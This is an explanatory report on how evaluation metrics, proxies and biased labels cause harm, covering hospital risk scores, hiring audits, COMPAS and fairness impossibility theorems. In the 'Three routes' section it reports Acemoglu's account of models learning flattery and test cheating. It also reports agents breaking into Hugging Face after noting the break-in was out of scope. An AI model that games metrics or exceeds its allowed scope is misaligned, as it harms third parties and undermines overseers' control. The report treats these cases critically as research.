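# When the evaluation metric is the source of harm in AI assessment

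## What a metric is and how it can cause harm

An evaluation metric is a rule that turns behaviour into a score. AI developers use metrics to compare and train their models. Buyers and regulators use them to decide which systems to accept, and hospitals, employers and public agencies run systems that score people. Because people act on these scores, a metric that rewards the wrong thing can cause harm. When a system does damage, investigators usually look for a fault in the software or data, and often they find one, but a bad metric can hurt people even when the software works as designed and the data is accurate.

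In an invented example, a hospital has one nurse who phones patients in the week after they go home, to catch those who are getting worse. The nurse can't phone everyone, so the hospital buys software to choose whom to call. The hospital and the vendor agree to judge the software by how well it predicts which patients will return to the hospital's own emergency department within 30 days. It becomes good at this. Patients who live nearby tend to come back, so it picks many of them. A man who lives two hours away by bus develops an infection, goes to a small clinic near home when the pain gets bad, and loses a leg. The software predicted that he wouldn't return to the hospital's emergency department, and he didn't, so its prediction counts as correct.

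### The parts of a metric

Suppose a hospital wants to know which patients need help, and records return visits to find out. Need is the construct, the thing the hospital wants to know about but cannot observe directly. A return visit is the proxy, the observable quantity recorded in its place. Health spending is another common proxy for need, with its own problems. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many of the harms researchers describe as unfairness in computer systems come directly from a mismatch between construct and proxy. Some of their constructs are abstract, like teacher effectiveness, but a mismatch can occur even with monthly income. Universal Credit, the British benefits system, added up the wages a claimant received over a rolling one-month period. Human Rights Watch, whose report Jacobs and Wallach cite, pointed out that someone who received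 £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and lose benefits as a result. The problem arose because the measuring period didn't line up with payday, and it involved no gaming or machine learning.

Part of the problem starts before anyone picks a proxy. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and Pangakis, 2024) observes that people who test AI systems tend to go from a vague idea to a test without first spelling out what the idea covers. The hospital did the same with "need", which could mean a risk of dying, of severe pain, or of an admission that a phone call would have prevented. Each of these would have to be measured from a different record.

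The label is the recorded outcome for each case, here a yes or no beside each patient's name. It can be wrong even when the proxy is good, for example if a clerk files a visit under the wrong patient. The grader is whoever or whatever decides what goes in the record. In the hospital, it might be the clerk who decides whether a broken wrist counts as a return visit. In tests of language models, it may be an answer key, a human rater or a second language model, known as a model judge.

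The next part is the scoring rule, which sets what each outcome is worth. The hospital gives one point for a correct prediction and none for a wrong one, so a wasted phone call counts the same as a missed infection, though probably nobody there thinks they are equally bad. Averaging then combines all the patients into one figure, and if few of them live far away, errors about those few barely change it. There are two cut-offs, the predicted risk above which the software flags a patient for a call and the hospital's pass mark of 80 percent correct. The last part is the decision, either about whether to phone a patient or about whether to keep the software or send it back, and without a decision the score would harm nobody.

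Researchers often use the word "metric" for the scoring formula alone. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), for example, counts the evaluation metric as one of four components of a predictive benchmark (a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models). The other three are the thing to predict, the split of the data into training and test sets, and the public leaderboard. This usage is reasonable for building a benchmark but too narrow for tracing harm, because the hospital's mistake was in what it chose to count, not in its formula. This report therefore uses the wider sense of the word, which covers everything from the outcome to the cut-off.

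### Reading a confusion matrix

Suppose the hospital tries the software out for a month before any phoning starts. (The order matters. Once the nurse is phoning, a successful call keeps a patient out of the emergency department, and the software's good pick then goes down as an error.) A table that sets predictions against labels is known as a confusion matrix. For 100 patients it might look like this:

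| | Came back within 30 days | Did not come back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flagged the patient | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Software did not flag the patient | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Twenty of the 100 came back, so the base rate is 20 percent. The software was right about 12 of those and 72 of the other 80, so its accuracy was 84 percent. A program that flagged nobody would have been 80 percent accurate.

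The error rates take more care, because each one divides by a different group of people:

- The false positive rate is the share of patients who did not come back whom the software flagged anyway: 8 out of 80, or 10 percent.
- The false negative rate is the share of patients who did come back whom it missed: 8 out of 20, or 40 percent.
- The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who came back: 12 out of 20, or 60 percent.

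So a vendor could truthfully advertise a false positive rate of 10 percent, while a nurse with the same table could truthfully complain that 40 percent of the patients on the call list had not needed the emergency department. Both figures count the same eight patients. All of these figures depend on the label, under which the man who lost his leg is one of the 72.

### Three routes from metric to harm

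A bad metric can lead to a wrong verdict about a system, give a training process the wrong target, or give people the wrong incentive. These problems require different remedies.

The hospital sees a score of 84 percent against a pass mark of 80, signs the contract and stops looking. Its verdict is wrong, and the error requires only that somebody believe the metric, not that anyone respond to it strategically. *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that a 1987 speech-recognition benchmark from DARPA, the US military's research agency, showed the best AI of the day doing no better than plain statistical methods, and that the result helped bring on a long slump in AI funding. The verdict may have been fair to the systems of the time, but the episode shows how much money and effort can depend on one set of scores. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*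 (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviews about 100 studies of the faults in benchmarks and finds that benchmarks nonetheless play a growing part in regulation.

A metric used in training shapes the system itself. In reinforcement learning, developers repeatedly adjust a model to earn a higher score, which reinforces whatever earns that score, including behaviour nobody wanted. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Acemoglu (2026) blames this process for several familiar failings of current models, including flattery, overconfident wrong answers and cheating on tests. His main example is an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing a task. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the break-in was out of scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This looks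 like a system that had learned to prioritise finishing the task over everything else, but it is only one line from a log. Acemoglu also suspects that each round of training on a narrow score distorts the model's behaviour elsewhere, though he concedes that the models are too opaque for anyone to know for sure.

People respond to scores as well, usually faster than software does. The University of Bonn (2023) gives the example of colonial Hanoi, where the French government paid a reward for every rat tail. The tail was meant to prove that the catcher had removed a rat from the sewers. Soon live rats were running about without tails, presumably because the catchers had released them to breed, and some residents set up rat farms. If managers at the invented hospital began to judge its wards by how few patients came back, the easiest way for staff to improve their ward's score would be to tell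 patients to try another hospital.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two sayings from the 1970s describe what happens to a measure under this kind of pressure. The British economist Charles Goodhart coined one at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, and a Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography traces the first reference to a paper on British monetary management. Central banks had been targeting whichever measure of the money supply had tracked incomes most steadily. Goodhart recalled in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the relationship then broke down worst for the measures they had chosen. His law states that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the most quoted version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The other saying, from the American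 psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people rely on a number for social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was supposed to monitor. One of Campbell's cases was a school experiment in Texarkana, where contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the children the answers to test items. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant say that Campbell arguably had the idea first, and that later writers have stretched Goodhart's law so far that its meaning may have become ambiguous.

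Goodhart has described his original remark as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a law of nature. Many targets do some good, and more recent mathematical work examines when they stop doing so. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises how the relationship between a score M and the real goal G changes as selection narrows to the very highest scorers. The result depends on whether G or the discrepancy ξ between score and goal has the heavier tail, meaning that it produces extreme values more often. If G does, the top scorers really are good, and pushing for higher scores continues to help. If ξ does, the top scorers are increasingly the ones with the largest errors. The relationship between score and goal then weakens to nothing and, in the worst cases, becomes negative, so that raising the score further makes things worse.

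*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a related result about the optimiser's ability. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the real goal. If the agent's abilities are limited enough, there is always some proxy that improves on the starting situation. These theorems concern idealised optimisers, so the hospital could not use them to work out how strongly its software can safely optimise a proxy. They do suggest that a proxy that is harmless when a weak agent optimises it can become dangerous when a more capable agent does.

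### Changing only the metric

A fairly simple way to check whether a metric is to blame is to change only the metric, keeping the system and the data fixed, and see whether the verdict or the harm changes. We call this the substitution test.

Suppose the hospital learns from nearby clinics' records that 10 of the 72 apparently healthy patients had gone there for urgent treatment. It changes the label to count urgent treatment anywhere. The patients and the software's picks are the same, but there are now 30 bad outcomes instead of 20, and the software missed 18 of them. Its false negative rate rises from 40 to 60 percent. Accuracy drops from 84 to 74 percent, which is below the pass mark, so the software now fails. The positive predictive value stays at 60 percent because the software had flagged none of the 10, so a hospital that tracked only that figure would not have noticed the change.

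The result is even clearer for Universal Credit. Counting each wage against the month it pays for, and changing nothing else, turns the false £2,000 back into £1,000. The test can also show that a metric is not the source of harm. If the neighbouring clinics had seen none of the hospital's patients, the label would have been fine, and the hospital would have to look for another cause, for instance by checking whether the nurse's calls help anybody.

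The test is harder to apply once a system has been trained on the metric. The hospital's software learned from return visits. Grading it by a better label exposes the problem, but the software still picks people who live nearby, and the man two hours away still gets no call. To help him, the hospital has to retrain the software, and then the system is no longer held constant. The software's fault is then partly the metric's, and regrading can't separate the two. Training a second copy on the same patients with only the label changed, then comparing the copies, can partly separate them. This takes an afternoon for a small hospital model, but for a large language model it is likely to be too expensive for anyone outside the company that built it, and often for the company too.

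*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco, Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that the measurements used to check AI models are not external to the models, because benchmarks feed directly into the reward that training maximises. It also claims that models adapt to an evaluation while it is under way, which seems too strong as a general statement. Grading a finished model does not change its weights. A benchmark affects the model only when a developer trains on it or on something close to it. In that case, a good score is weak evidence of anything beyond performance on the benchmark.

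### Whether blaming the metric lets people off

Some readers will object that blaming a faulty metric excuses the people who chose it. Somebody at the hospital chose return visits, quite possibly because they were already in the database, and saying that "the metric" cost a man his leg obscures that decision. The history of Goodhart's law gives this objection some support. Goodhart noted that authorities who set a target often want to be able to claim success, and may look away when they see others manipulating the result. Acemoglu also asks whose objectives AI systems are supposed to serve, and points out that the interests of AI company leaders differ from those of workers.

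Choosing a metric is a decision that outsiders can examine like any other, as Jacobs (2021) argues in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*. The assumptions inside a measurement are decisions that reflect somebody's values, but they tend to escape notice because they look technical. Jacobs gives the example of an employer who measures the quality of staff by their average salary over the past three years. Even if nobody at the firm decided to favour men, the measure carries existing pay gaps into the next round of promotions. Once the measure is written down, outsiders can ask who chose salary, what else they considered and who stood to lose by it. The answers make it easier to hold people accountable than a general complaint that the algorithm was biased.

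This only works if outsiders can see the metric. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) describes the dilemma that publishing a metric makes it easier to game, but an analyst who sees a system with its metrics blacked out will probably misunderstand how it works. The choice looks easy for the hospital, because patients are unlikely to move house to get a phone call. It is much harder for a benchmark that AI companies compete to top.

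## Outcomes that stand in for the real goal

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, compared a commercial algorithm's predictions with what later happened to patients, which outsiders can seldom do. American health systems use the algorithm to pick patients for extra care. The study found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The algorithm did not use race, and it was good at its official task of predicting each patient's cost. But hospitals used predicted cost to decide who most needed help.

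### A risk score that predicted spending

The extra care comes from "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and more appointments. These programmes are expensive, so places are scarce. By industry estimates, tools like this score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

Obermeyer and colleagues studied primary care patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. All had insurance, and 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, to produce a risk score for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolment.

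At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores. The researchers calculated from earlier medical studies that the gap in diabetes severity alone would imply a 30 percent difference in death rates.

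Yet the score looked fair when compared with costs. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. At the median score, the figures were $5,147 and $4,995. An auditor who checked only whether Black and White patients with the same score had similar costs would have passed the algorithm.

Both results can be true because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients had $1,801 less in costs per year. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but their emergency and dialysis costs were higher, roughly as one would expect if they were getting treatment late. The paper discusses several possible reasons, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients, but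 does not establish how much each contributes.

To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a fairer list. They replaced a White patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient from below it, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically identified for help rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This result, the study's most famous, relied on the illnesses patients turned out to have, and no algorithm could have predicted them all.

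### What happened when the label changed

The researchers also ran the more demanding form of the substitution test, which involves retraining. They built three models from the same patients and inputs, changing only the label. One model predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. They then took the patients they had kept out of training and looked at the roughly 3 percent each model scored highest.

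| Label used in training | Black share of top group | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the three models as performing similarly well, which seems to slightly overrate the cost model. Its top group accounted for nearly 30 percent fewer chronic conditions than the illness model's top group. A hospital looking for sick people therefore had a reason to prefer the illness label even if it had no interest in racial equity.

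The 26.7 percent is also far below the simulation's 46.5 percent. A real model has only last year's claims to work with, so a hospital that switched to a new label would not reach the larger figure.

Human review did not fix much either. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. If the hospital had kept the same enrollment rate in each band of scores but chosen patients at random within the band, the figure would have been 18.3 percent. Choosing those with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised it to 26.9 percent.

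When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. In that dataset, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Together, they then kept the inputs and training process the same but tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

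### When a proxy misleads

No proxy matches its construct exactly, so it helps to know which mismatches do damage. The simplest version of the problem is:

proxy = construct + error that depends on the group

or P = C + e_g. Here P is what the hospital actually spends on a patient, C is what it would spend if it treated everyone's illnesses equally fully, and e_g is the shortfall or excess for the patient's group g. Suppose an algorithm predicts P perfectly. A patient from group A and a patient from group B get the same score when C_A + e_A = C_B + e_B. Rearranging gives C_B − C_A = e_A − e_B. If spending on group B falls $4,000 short and spending on group A doesn't, a patient in group B must have $4,000 more of illness to get the same score.

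Take ten invented patients, five in each group. The groups are equally ill, and full treatment costs $3,000 per chronic condition.

| Chronic conditions | Spending on the patient in group A | Spending on the patient in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | $18,000 | $14,000 |
| 5 | $15,000 | $11,000 |
| 4 | $12,000 | $8,000 |
| 3 | $9,000 | $5,000 |
| 2 | $6,000 | $2,000 |

The programme has four places. If the hospital ranks patients by spending, three places go to group A and one to group B, and a patient with four conditions gets in ahead of a patient with five. If it ranks them by conditions, each group gets two places. A more accurate algorithm would not help, because this one already predicts spending exactly. Checking how well spending tracks illness overall would not help either, because the correlation across the ten patients is 0.90, which most people would consider excellent.

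Real algorithms predict imperfectly, from a set of inputs X such as age and past claims. What they estimate is the average of the proxy among people with the same inputs:

E[P | X] = E[C | X] + E[e | X]

The last term, E[e | X], distorts the ranking when the proxy's error varies with something the inputs reveal. If a clerk makes random typing errors in the bills, the errors are unrelated to X, so E[e | X] is the same for everyone and the ranking doesn't change. It also doesn't change if the hospital underspends on every patient by $4,000. Removing race from the inputs is a weak remedy because past spending can reveal much of the same information.

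This also upsets the usual advice to give a model all the data available. With a biased label, additional inputs may help the model to predict the error. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, worked out when this happens. Let Y be the true outcome, X the existing inputs, Z an extra one, and Ŷ the model's prediction of the proxy from X and Z together. Their theorem implies that adding Z brings the predictions closer to the true outcome, as measured by mean squared error, only if

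2 E[Cov(Ŷ, Y | X)] > E[Var(Ŷ | X)]

The right-hand side is how much Z moves the predictions among people who otherwise look the same. The left-hand side is twice the extent to which those movements track the true outcome. If Z moves predictions in the wrong direction, the left-hand side is negative and the model is more accurate without Z. In the simplest case, Z is an input that goes up with the proxy but down with the true outcome when the other inputs are held fixed. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that if the label differs from the truth only by independent noise, the usual advice is right and extra inputs do no harm.

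Their main example is arrests as a proxy for crime, but they also tested the idea on a synthetic version of the hospital data, which Obermeyer's team had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and one with 128. The smaller model used only inputs about current health and left out past spending and demographics. It found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, whatever the size of the programme, and it enrolled more Black patients.

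Past spending might mislead about how sick a patient is. If two patients have identical diagnoses on file, the one who rarely sees a doctor will have spent less and will probably spend less next year. That patient may also have undiagnosed illnesses.

The rule is hard to apply because it requires knowing how an input relates to the true outcome, and a developer with good data on that outcome would normally use it as the label. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small sample of people, or simulating it under a range of assumptions to see whether the choice of inputs changes.

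### Biased labels in the test

Obermeyer's team had medical records to compare with the cost label, so they could show that the label was biased. Many developers have only the biased label and use it both to train the model and to test it. The test can then miss the bias that the model learned from the label.

Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Fairness*, found a way to measure this with data from an audit study, an experiment in which researchers send employers invented applications that differ only in one trait, in this case age. Economists had sent about 40,000 résumés to more than 13,000 job openings in retail sales, administration, cleaning and security in 11 American cities. Employers called back 19 percent of applicants aged about 30 and 14 percent of those aged about 50 or 65. The résumés were otherwise comparable, so without discrimination the two rates should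 have been about equal.

The team trained two standard classifiers, a random forest and a neural network, to imitate the employers' decisions, as a firm might do to automate its screening. They also applied a common fix for bias, randomly deleting rejected older applicants from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate. To check the result, they compared false positive rates, where a false positive is any callback labeled as undeserved.

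Judged by the employers' original labels, the fix seemed to have overcorrected slightly in favour of older applicants, with the random forest's false positive rate 3.1 percentage points lower for younger ones. The team then repaired the test labels by estimating how much each applicant's age had affected the chance of a callback, and switching the decisions that age seemed most likely to have determined until the two groups' rates were equal. Against the repaired labels, a random forest trained by the same method favoured younger applicants by 4.2 points. The gap for the neural network was 9.5 points, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of roughly 10 percent.

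When prejudiced decisions serve as the labels, copying them counts as accuracy, and an invented example from Sariola and colleagues shows how much bias this can hide. Employers reject 100 younger and 100 older applicants, and a classifier wrongly selects 30 of the younger ones and 20 of the older ones, so the false positive rates differ by 10 points. Suppose another 20 younger applicants got callbacks only because of their age, and the classifier selected 15 of them. Those 15 selections had counted as correct, but they are errors once the labels are corrected, and the false positive rate for younger applicants rises to 45 out of 120, or 37.5 percent. Suppose also that 20 of the rejected older applicants deserved callbacks, including 15 whom the classifier had selected. Those 15 are no longer errors, so the older group's rate drops to 5 out of 80, or 6.25 percent. The gap is now about 31 points,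 though the classifier's decisions are the same.

The error grew with the discrimination. When the team altered the data to roughly double the employers' bias, the random forest appeared to favour older applicants by 3.8 points but favoured younger ones by 13.3 points after the repair. Repairing the training labels as well helped considerably. In the original data it cut the random forest's gap from 4.2 points to 1.7, at the cost of a slightly lower AUC. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant who got a callback scores higher than a randomly chosen one who did not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.)

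The exact sizes are uncertain. Before any repair, the two classifiers predicted callbacks poorly, with AUCs of only about 0.58 and 0.59. That is unsurprising because the résumés were designed to be alike, but it makes the classifiers an uncertain guide to commercial hiring software. The repaired labels are also estimates. Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the applicants' true quality, and that the choice of which labels to switch could introduce its own biases. An ordinary employer would find the labels even harder to repair, because its older and younger applicants may differ in experience or skills, and it has no experiment to show what the callback rates ought to be.

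### Is cost ever the right target?

Sometimes the real goal is to predict cost. An insurer setting next year's budget needs to know what it will spend, including the effects of unequal access to care. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* (2024), which concerns patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, compares predicted with observed costs for each racial and ethnic group. This is a reasonable way to check a cost forecast but would be a poor way to check a list of people who need nurses. The algorithm that Obermeyer's team studied would have passed the same check.

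The manufacturer could also argue that the care programmes were partly meant to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that this made predicting cost a reasonable choice. It was also standard practice. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost. But the programmes save money mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Even a hospital that cared only about its budget would therefore have done better to predict avoidable costs, and changing the label in this way alone raised the Black share of the top group from 14.1 to 21 percent.

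A more serious objection is that the alternatives are biased too. A count of chronic conditions includes only diagnosed ones, and people who struggle to see a doctor have fewer chances to be diagnosed. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) warns that recorded diagnoses reflect clinicians' judgement and limited resources as well as disease. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reanalysed the hospital data using a measure based on how readily a model learns the patterns in each group. The difference between Black and White patients disappeared among high-risk patients when chronic conditions replaced cost as the label, but it remained significant among low-risk patients for every label. If Black patients' illnesses are more likely to go undiagnosed, the 26.7 percent in the retraining experiment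 is probably too low.

Better labels can also be expensive, but sometimes researchers can get them by asking patients. Slides published by the National Academies describe an algorithm that reads X-rays of arthritic knees. Doctors usually grade these X-rays on a standard scale of severity, but a racial gap in pain remains among patients with the same grade. When researchers trained the algorithm on patients' reports of pain instead of doctors' grades, its readings accounted for much of the gap. The images contained signs of the pain that the standard scale had missed.

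Obermeyer's three labels also came from records the hospital already held. A developer who can't decide between imperfect labels can train a model on each and compare the lists of people selected. The choice hardly matters if the lists are nearly the same, but if one group's share doubles from one list to another, somebody should have to explain the choice before the hospital uses any of the models.

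### Checklists and regulation since 2019

The study quickly became a standard warning in health care. After working with dozens of health providers, insurers, technology companies and regulators, two of its authors helped write *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for organisations that want to find such problems in their own software. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022), which its authors tested on models that predict hospital readmission, asks whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024) asks the people who compile datasets to record who chose each label and how, and to highlight labels at high risk of bias, including proxies such as health costs.

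The US Department of Health and Human Services went further than these recommendations in 2024 with a rule against discrimination in the use of "patient care decision support tools". According to *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*, by the law firm Manatt, the term includes tools for screening and risk assessment, and health providers must make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination. But the National Health Law Program points out in *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* that the definition leaves out many of the tools that health care organisations use.

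The rule also focuses mainly on a tool's inputs. Crowell & Moring explain in *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* that a provider should look into a tool if it has reason to believe the tool uses variables measuring race, sex, age or certain other characteristics. The algorithm in Obermeyer's study used age and sex, so it would probably have attracted some scrutiny. But race was not among its inputs, and a list of them would have revealed nothing about the label. The duty also applies if a provider "knows or should know" that a tool could result in discrimination. That wording seems to fit biased proxies better, since a hospital that now buys a cost score to find its sickest patients has little excuse for not knowing about the problem. Even so, the department declined to require any specific remedy, so the rule does not oblige the hospital to change the label.

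## Why fairness metrics cannot all be satisfied

People who accept the same label can still disagree about whether a score treats two groups fairly. The best-known disagreement is about COMPAS, a tool that courts in many parts of the United States use when deciding bail, sentences and parole. It scores each defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, based on questions about matters such as past arrests, work, housing and drug use, but not race.

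In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the COMPAS risk scores of thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them police had arrested again within two years. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of White defendants as higher risk. Among those with a new arrest, it had rated 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of White defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

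Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk rating was equally predictive for Black and White defendants, since about 60 percent of people in each group with that rating reoffended. ProPublica accepted this figure but pointed out, also correctly, that the errors still fell mostly on Black defendants.

### Four ways to compare groups

The dispute involved three common definitions of fairness, and a fourth often comes up in hiring and admissions:

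- Calibration within groups: people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome, whichever group they belong to. If the score is a probability, 30 percent of the people who score 30 percent should reoffend, in each group.
- Predictive parity: the positive predictive value is equal across groups, so flagged people are equally likely to reoffend.
- Error rate balance, also called equalized odds: the false positive rate and the false negative rate are both equal across groups.
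- Demographic parity, also called statistical parity: the tool flags the same share of each group.

Northpointe relied on predictive parity, while ProPublica complained that COMPAS lacked error rate balance. Other researchers found that COMPAS was also roughly calibrated. Calibration doesn't guarantee predictive parity, because most of the flagged people in one group may score just over the cut-off while those in the other score far above it.

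Even the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* at one point confuses the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong, which is one minus the positive predictive value. The dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe depended on the difference between these two measures.

### The arithmetic behind the dispute

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, equal predictive values lead to unequal error rates. The derivation uses only the confusion matrix. In a group of N people with base rate p, pN people reoffend.

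The tool catches all the reoffenders except the share it misses, so the number of true positives is

TP = (1 − FNR) × pN

The positive predictive value, PPV, is TP / (TP + FP). Rearranging gives the number of false positives:

FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV

The false positive rate divides this by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate but different base rates, they must have different false positive rates. The derivation doesn't depend on how the tool works, so the result applies equally to a judge's hunches.

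In the Broward data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of White defendants reoffended. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 for both groups, and that it scores 1,000 people from each. Of the Black defendants, 510 reoffend and the tool flags about 332 of them. For 60 percent of its flags to be right, it must also flag about 221 of the 490 who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of 45 percent. Of the White defendants, 390 reoffend and the tool flags about 254 of them. It must also flag about 169 of the 610 who don't, a false positive rate of 28 percent.

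A developer who dislikes this result can move the inequality somewhere else:

| Equal for both groups | Unequal as a result | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV 60%, FNR 35% | False positive rate | 45% | 28% |
| PPV 60%, FPR 30% | False negative rate | 57% | 30% |
| FPR 30%, FNR 35% | Positive predictive value | 69% | 58% |

The last row meets ProPublica's criterion, but a "high risk" rating indicates a different level of risk for each group. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat a flagged Black defendant more harshly than a flagged White one.

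ProPublica counted every score above 4 as higher risk. Some critics objected to this cut-off and suggested 7 instead, but Chouldechova found large gaps in the error rates at 7 too.

### The general theorem

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores that have no cut-off. It considers calibration within groups and two kinds of balance: people who reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who don't. A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect.

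A short argument shows why. Let x be the average score of the people in a group who reoffend and y the average score of those who don't. If the score is calibrated, the group's overall average must equal its base rate:

px + (1 − p)y = p

which rearranges to (1 − p)y = p(1 − x). Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If one group has a base rate of 50 percent, then y = 1 − x. If the other has a base rate of 20 percent, then y = (1 − x)/4. Both equations can hold only if x is 1 and y is 0, which means that everyone who reoffends gets a score of 100 percent and everyone else gets zero.

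Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy all three conditions, but they don't guarantee it. The easiest way to satisfy them is to give everyone the same score, which is useless for distinguishing between people. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet the three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

*Bias in criminal risk scores is mathematically inevitable, researchers say* (Wisconsin State Public Defender, 2017) reported that several research groups reached such conclusions independently at about the same time. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) note in *The Pokémon Theorem* that researchers on educational and employment tests had already proved in the 1960s and 1970s that their own definitions of fairness conflicted. Matsui Smola and Smola also show that using demographic parity doesn't avoid the conflict. If base rates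 differ between groups, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of demographic parity, error rate balance at every cut-off, and calibration.

The paper's main theorem is that no finite checklist of criteria can certify a model as fair, because if the two groups' data differ at all, the model can pass every test on the list and still fail one that isn't on it. This seems right as mathematics, but the standard is very demanding because it counts any difference between the groups' data as a potential violation, including many that would worry nobody.

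### A fixed total of unfairness

The impossibility theorems don't tell a developer how large the violations have to be. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, found an exact answer for any score that is globally calibrated, meaning that it is calibrated when both groups are pooled together:

weighted imbalance + weighted miscalibration = mean squared error × difference in group share

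Imbalance is the gap between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is the gap between the groups' actual rates of reoffending among people with the same score. The weight on each gap is the share of all people it covers, multiplied by s(1 − s), where s is one group's share of those people. A gap therefore counts for more if it covers many people and if both groups are well represented among them. The difference in group share is that group's share of the people who reoffended minus its share of the people who did not.

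Imagine 60 defendants, 30 in each of two groups, and a score that is either 80 or 20 percent:

| | Score 80% | Score 20% | Reoffend in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20 people, 16 reoffend | 10 people, 2 reoffend | 18 of 30 |
| Group B | 10 people, 8 reoffend | 20 people, 4 reoffend | 12 of 30 |

The score is calibrated in each group, so miscalibration is zero. Group A makes up 18 of the 30 reoffenders and 12 of the 30 others, so the difference in group share is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Of every ten people who score 80 percent, eight reoffend and two don't, so the score is off by 0.2 for eight of them and by 0.8 for the other two. The mean squared error is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, and it is the same for people who score 20 percent. The right-hand side, which Elzayn and Goldin call the total unfairness budget, is therefore 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.032.

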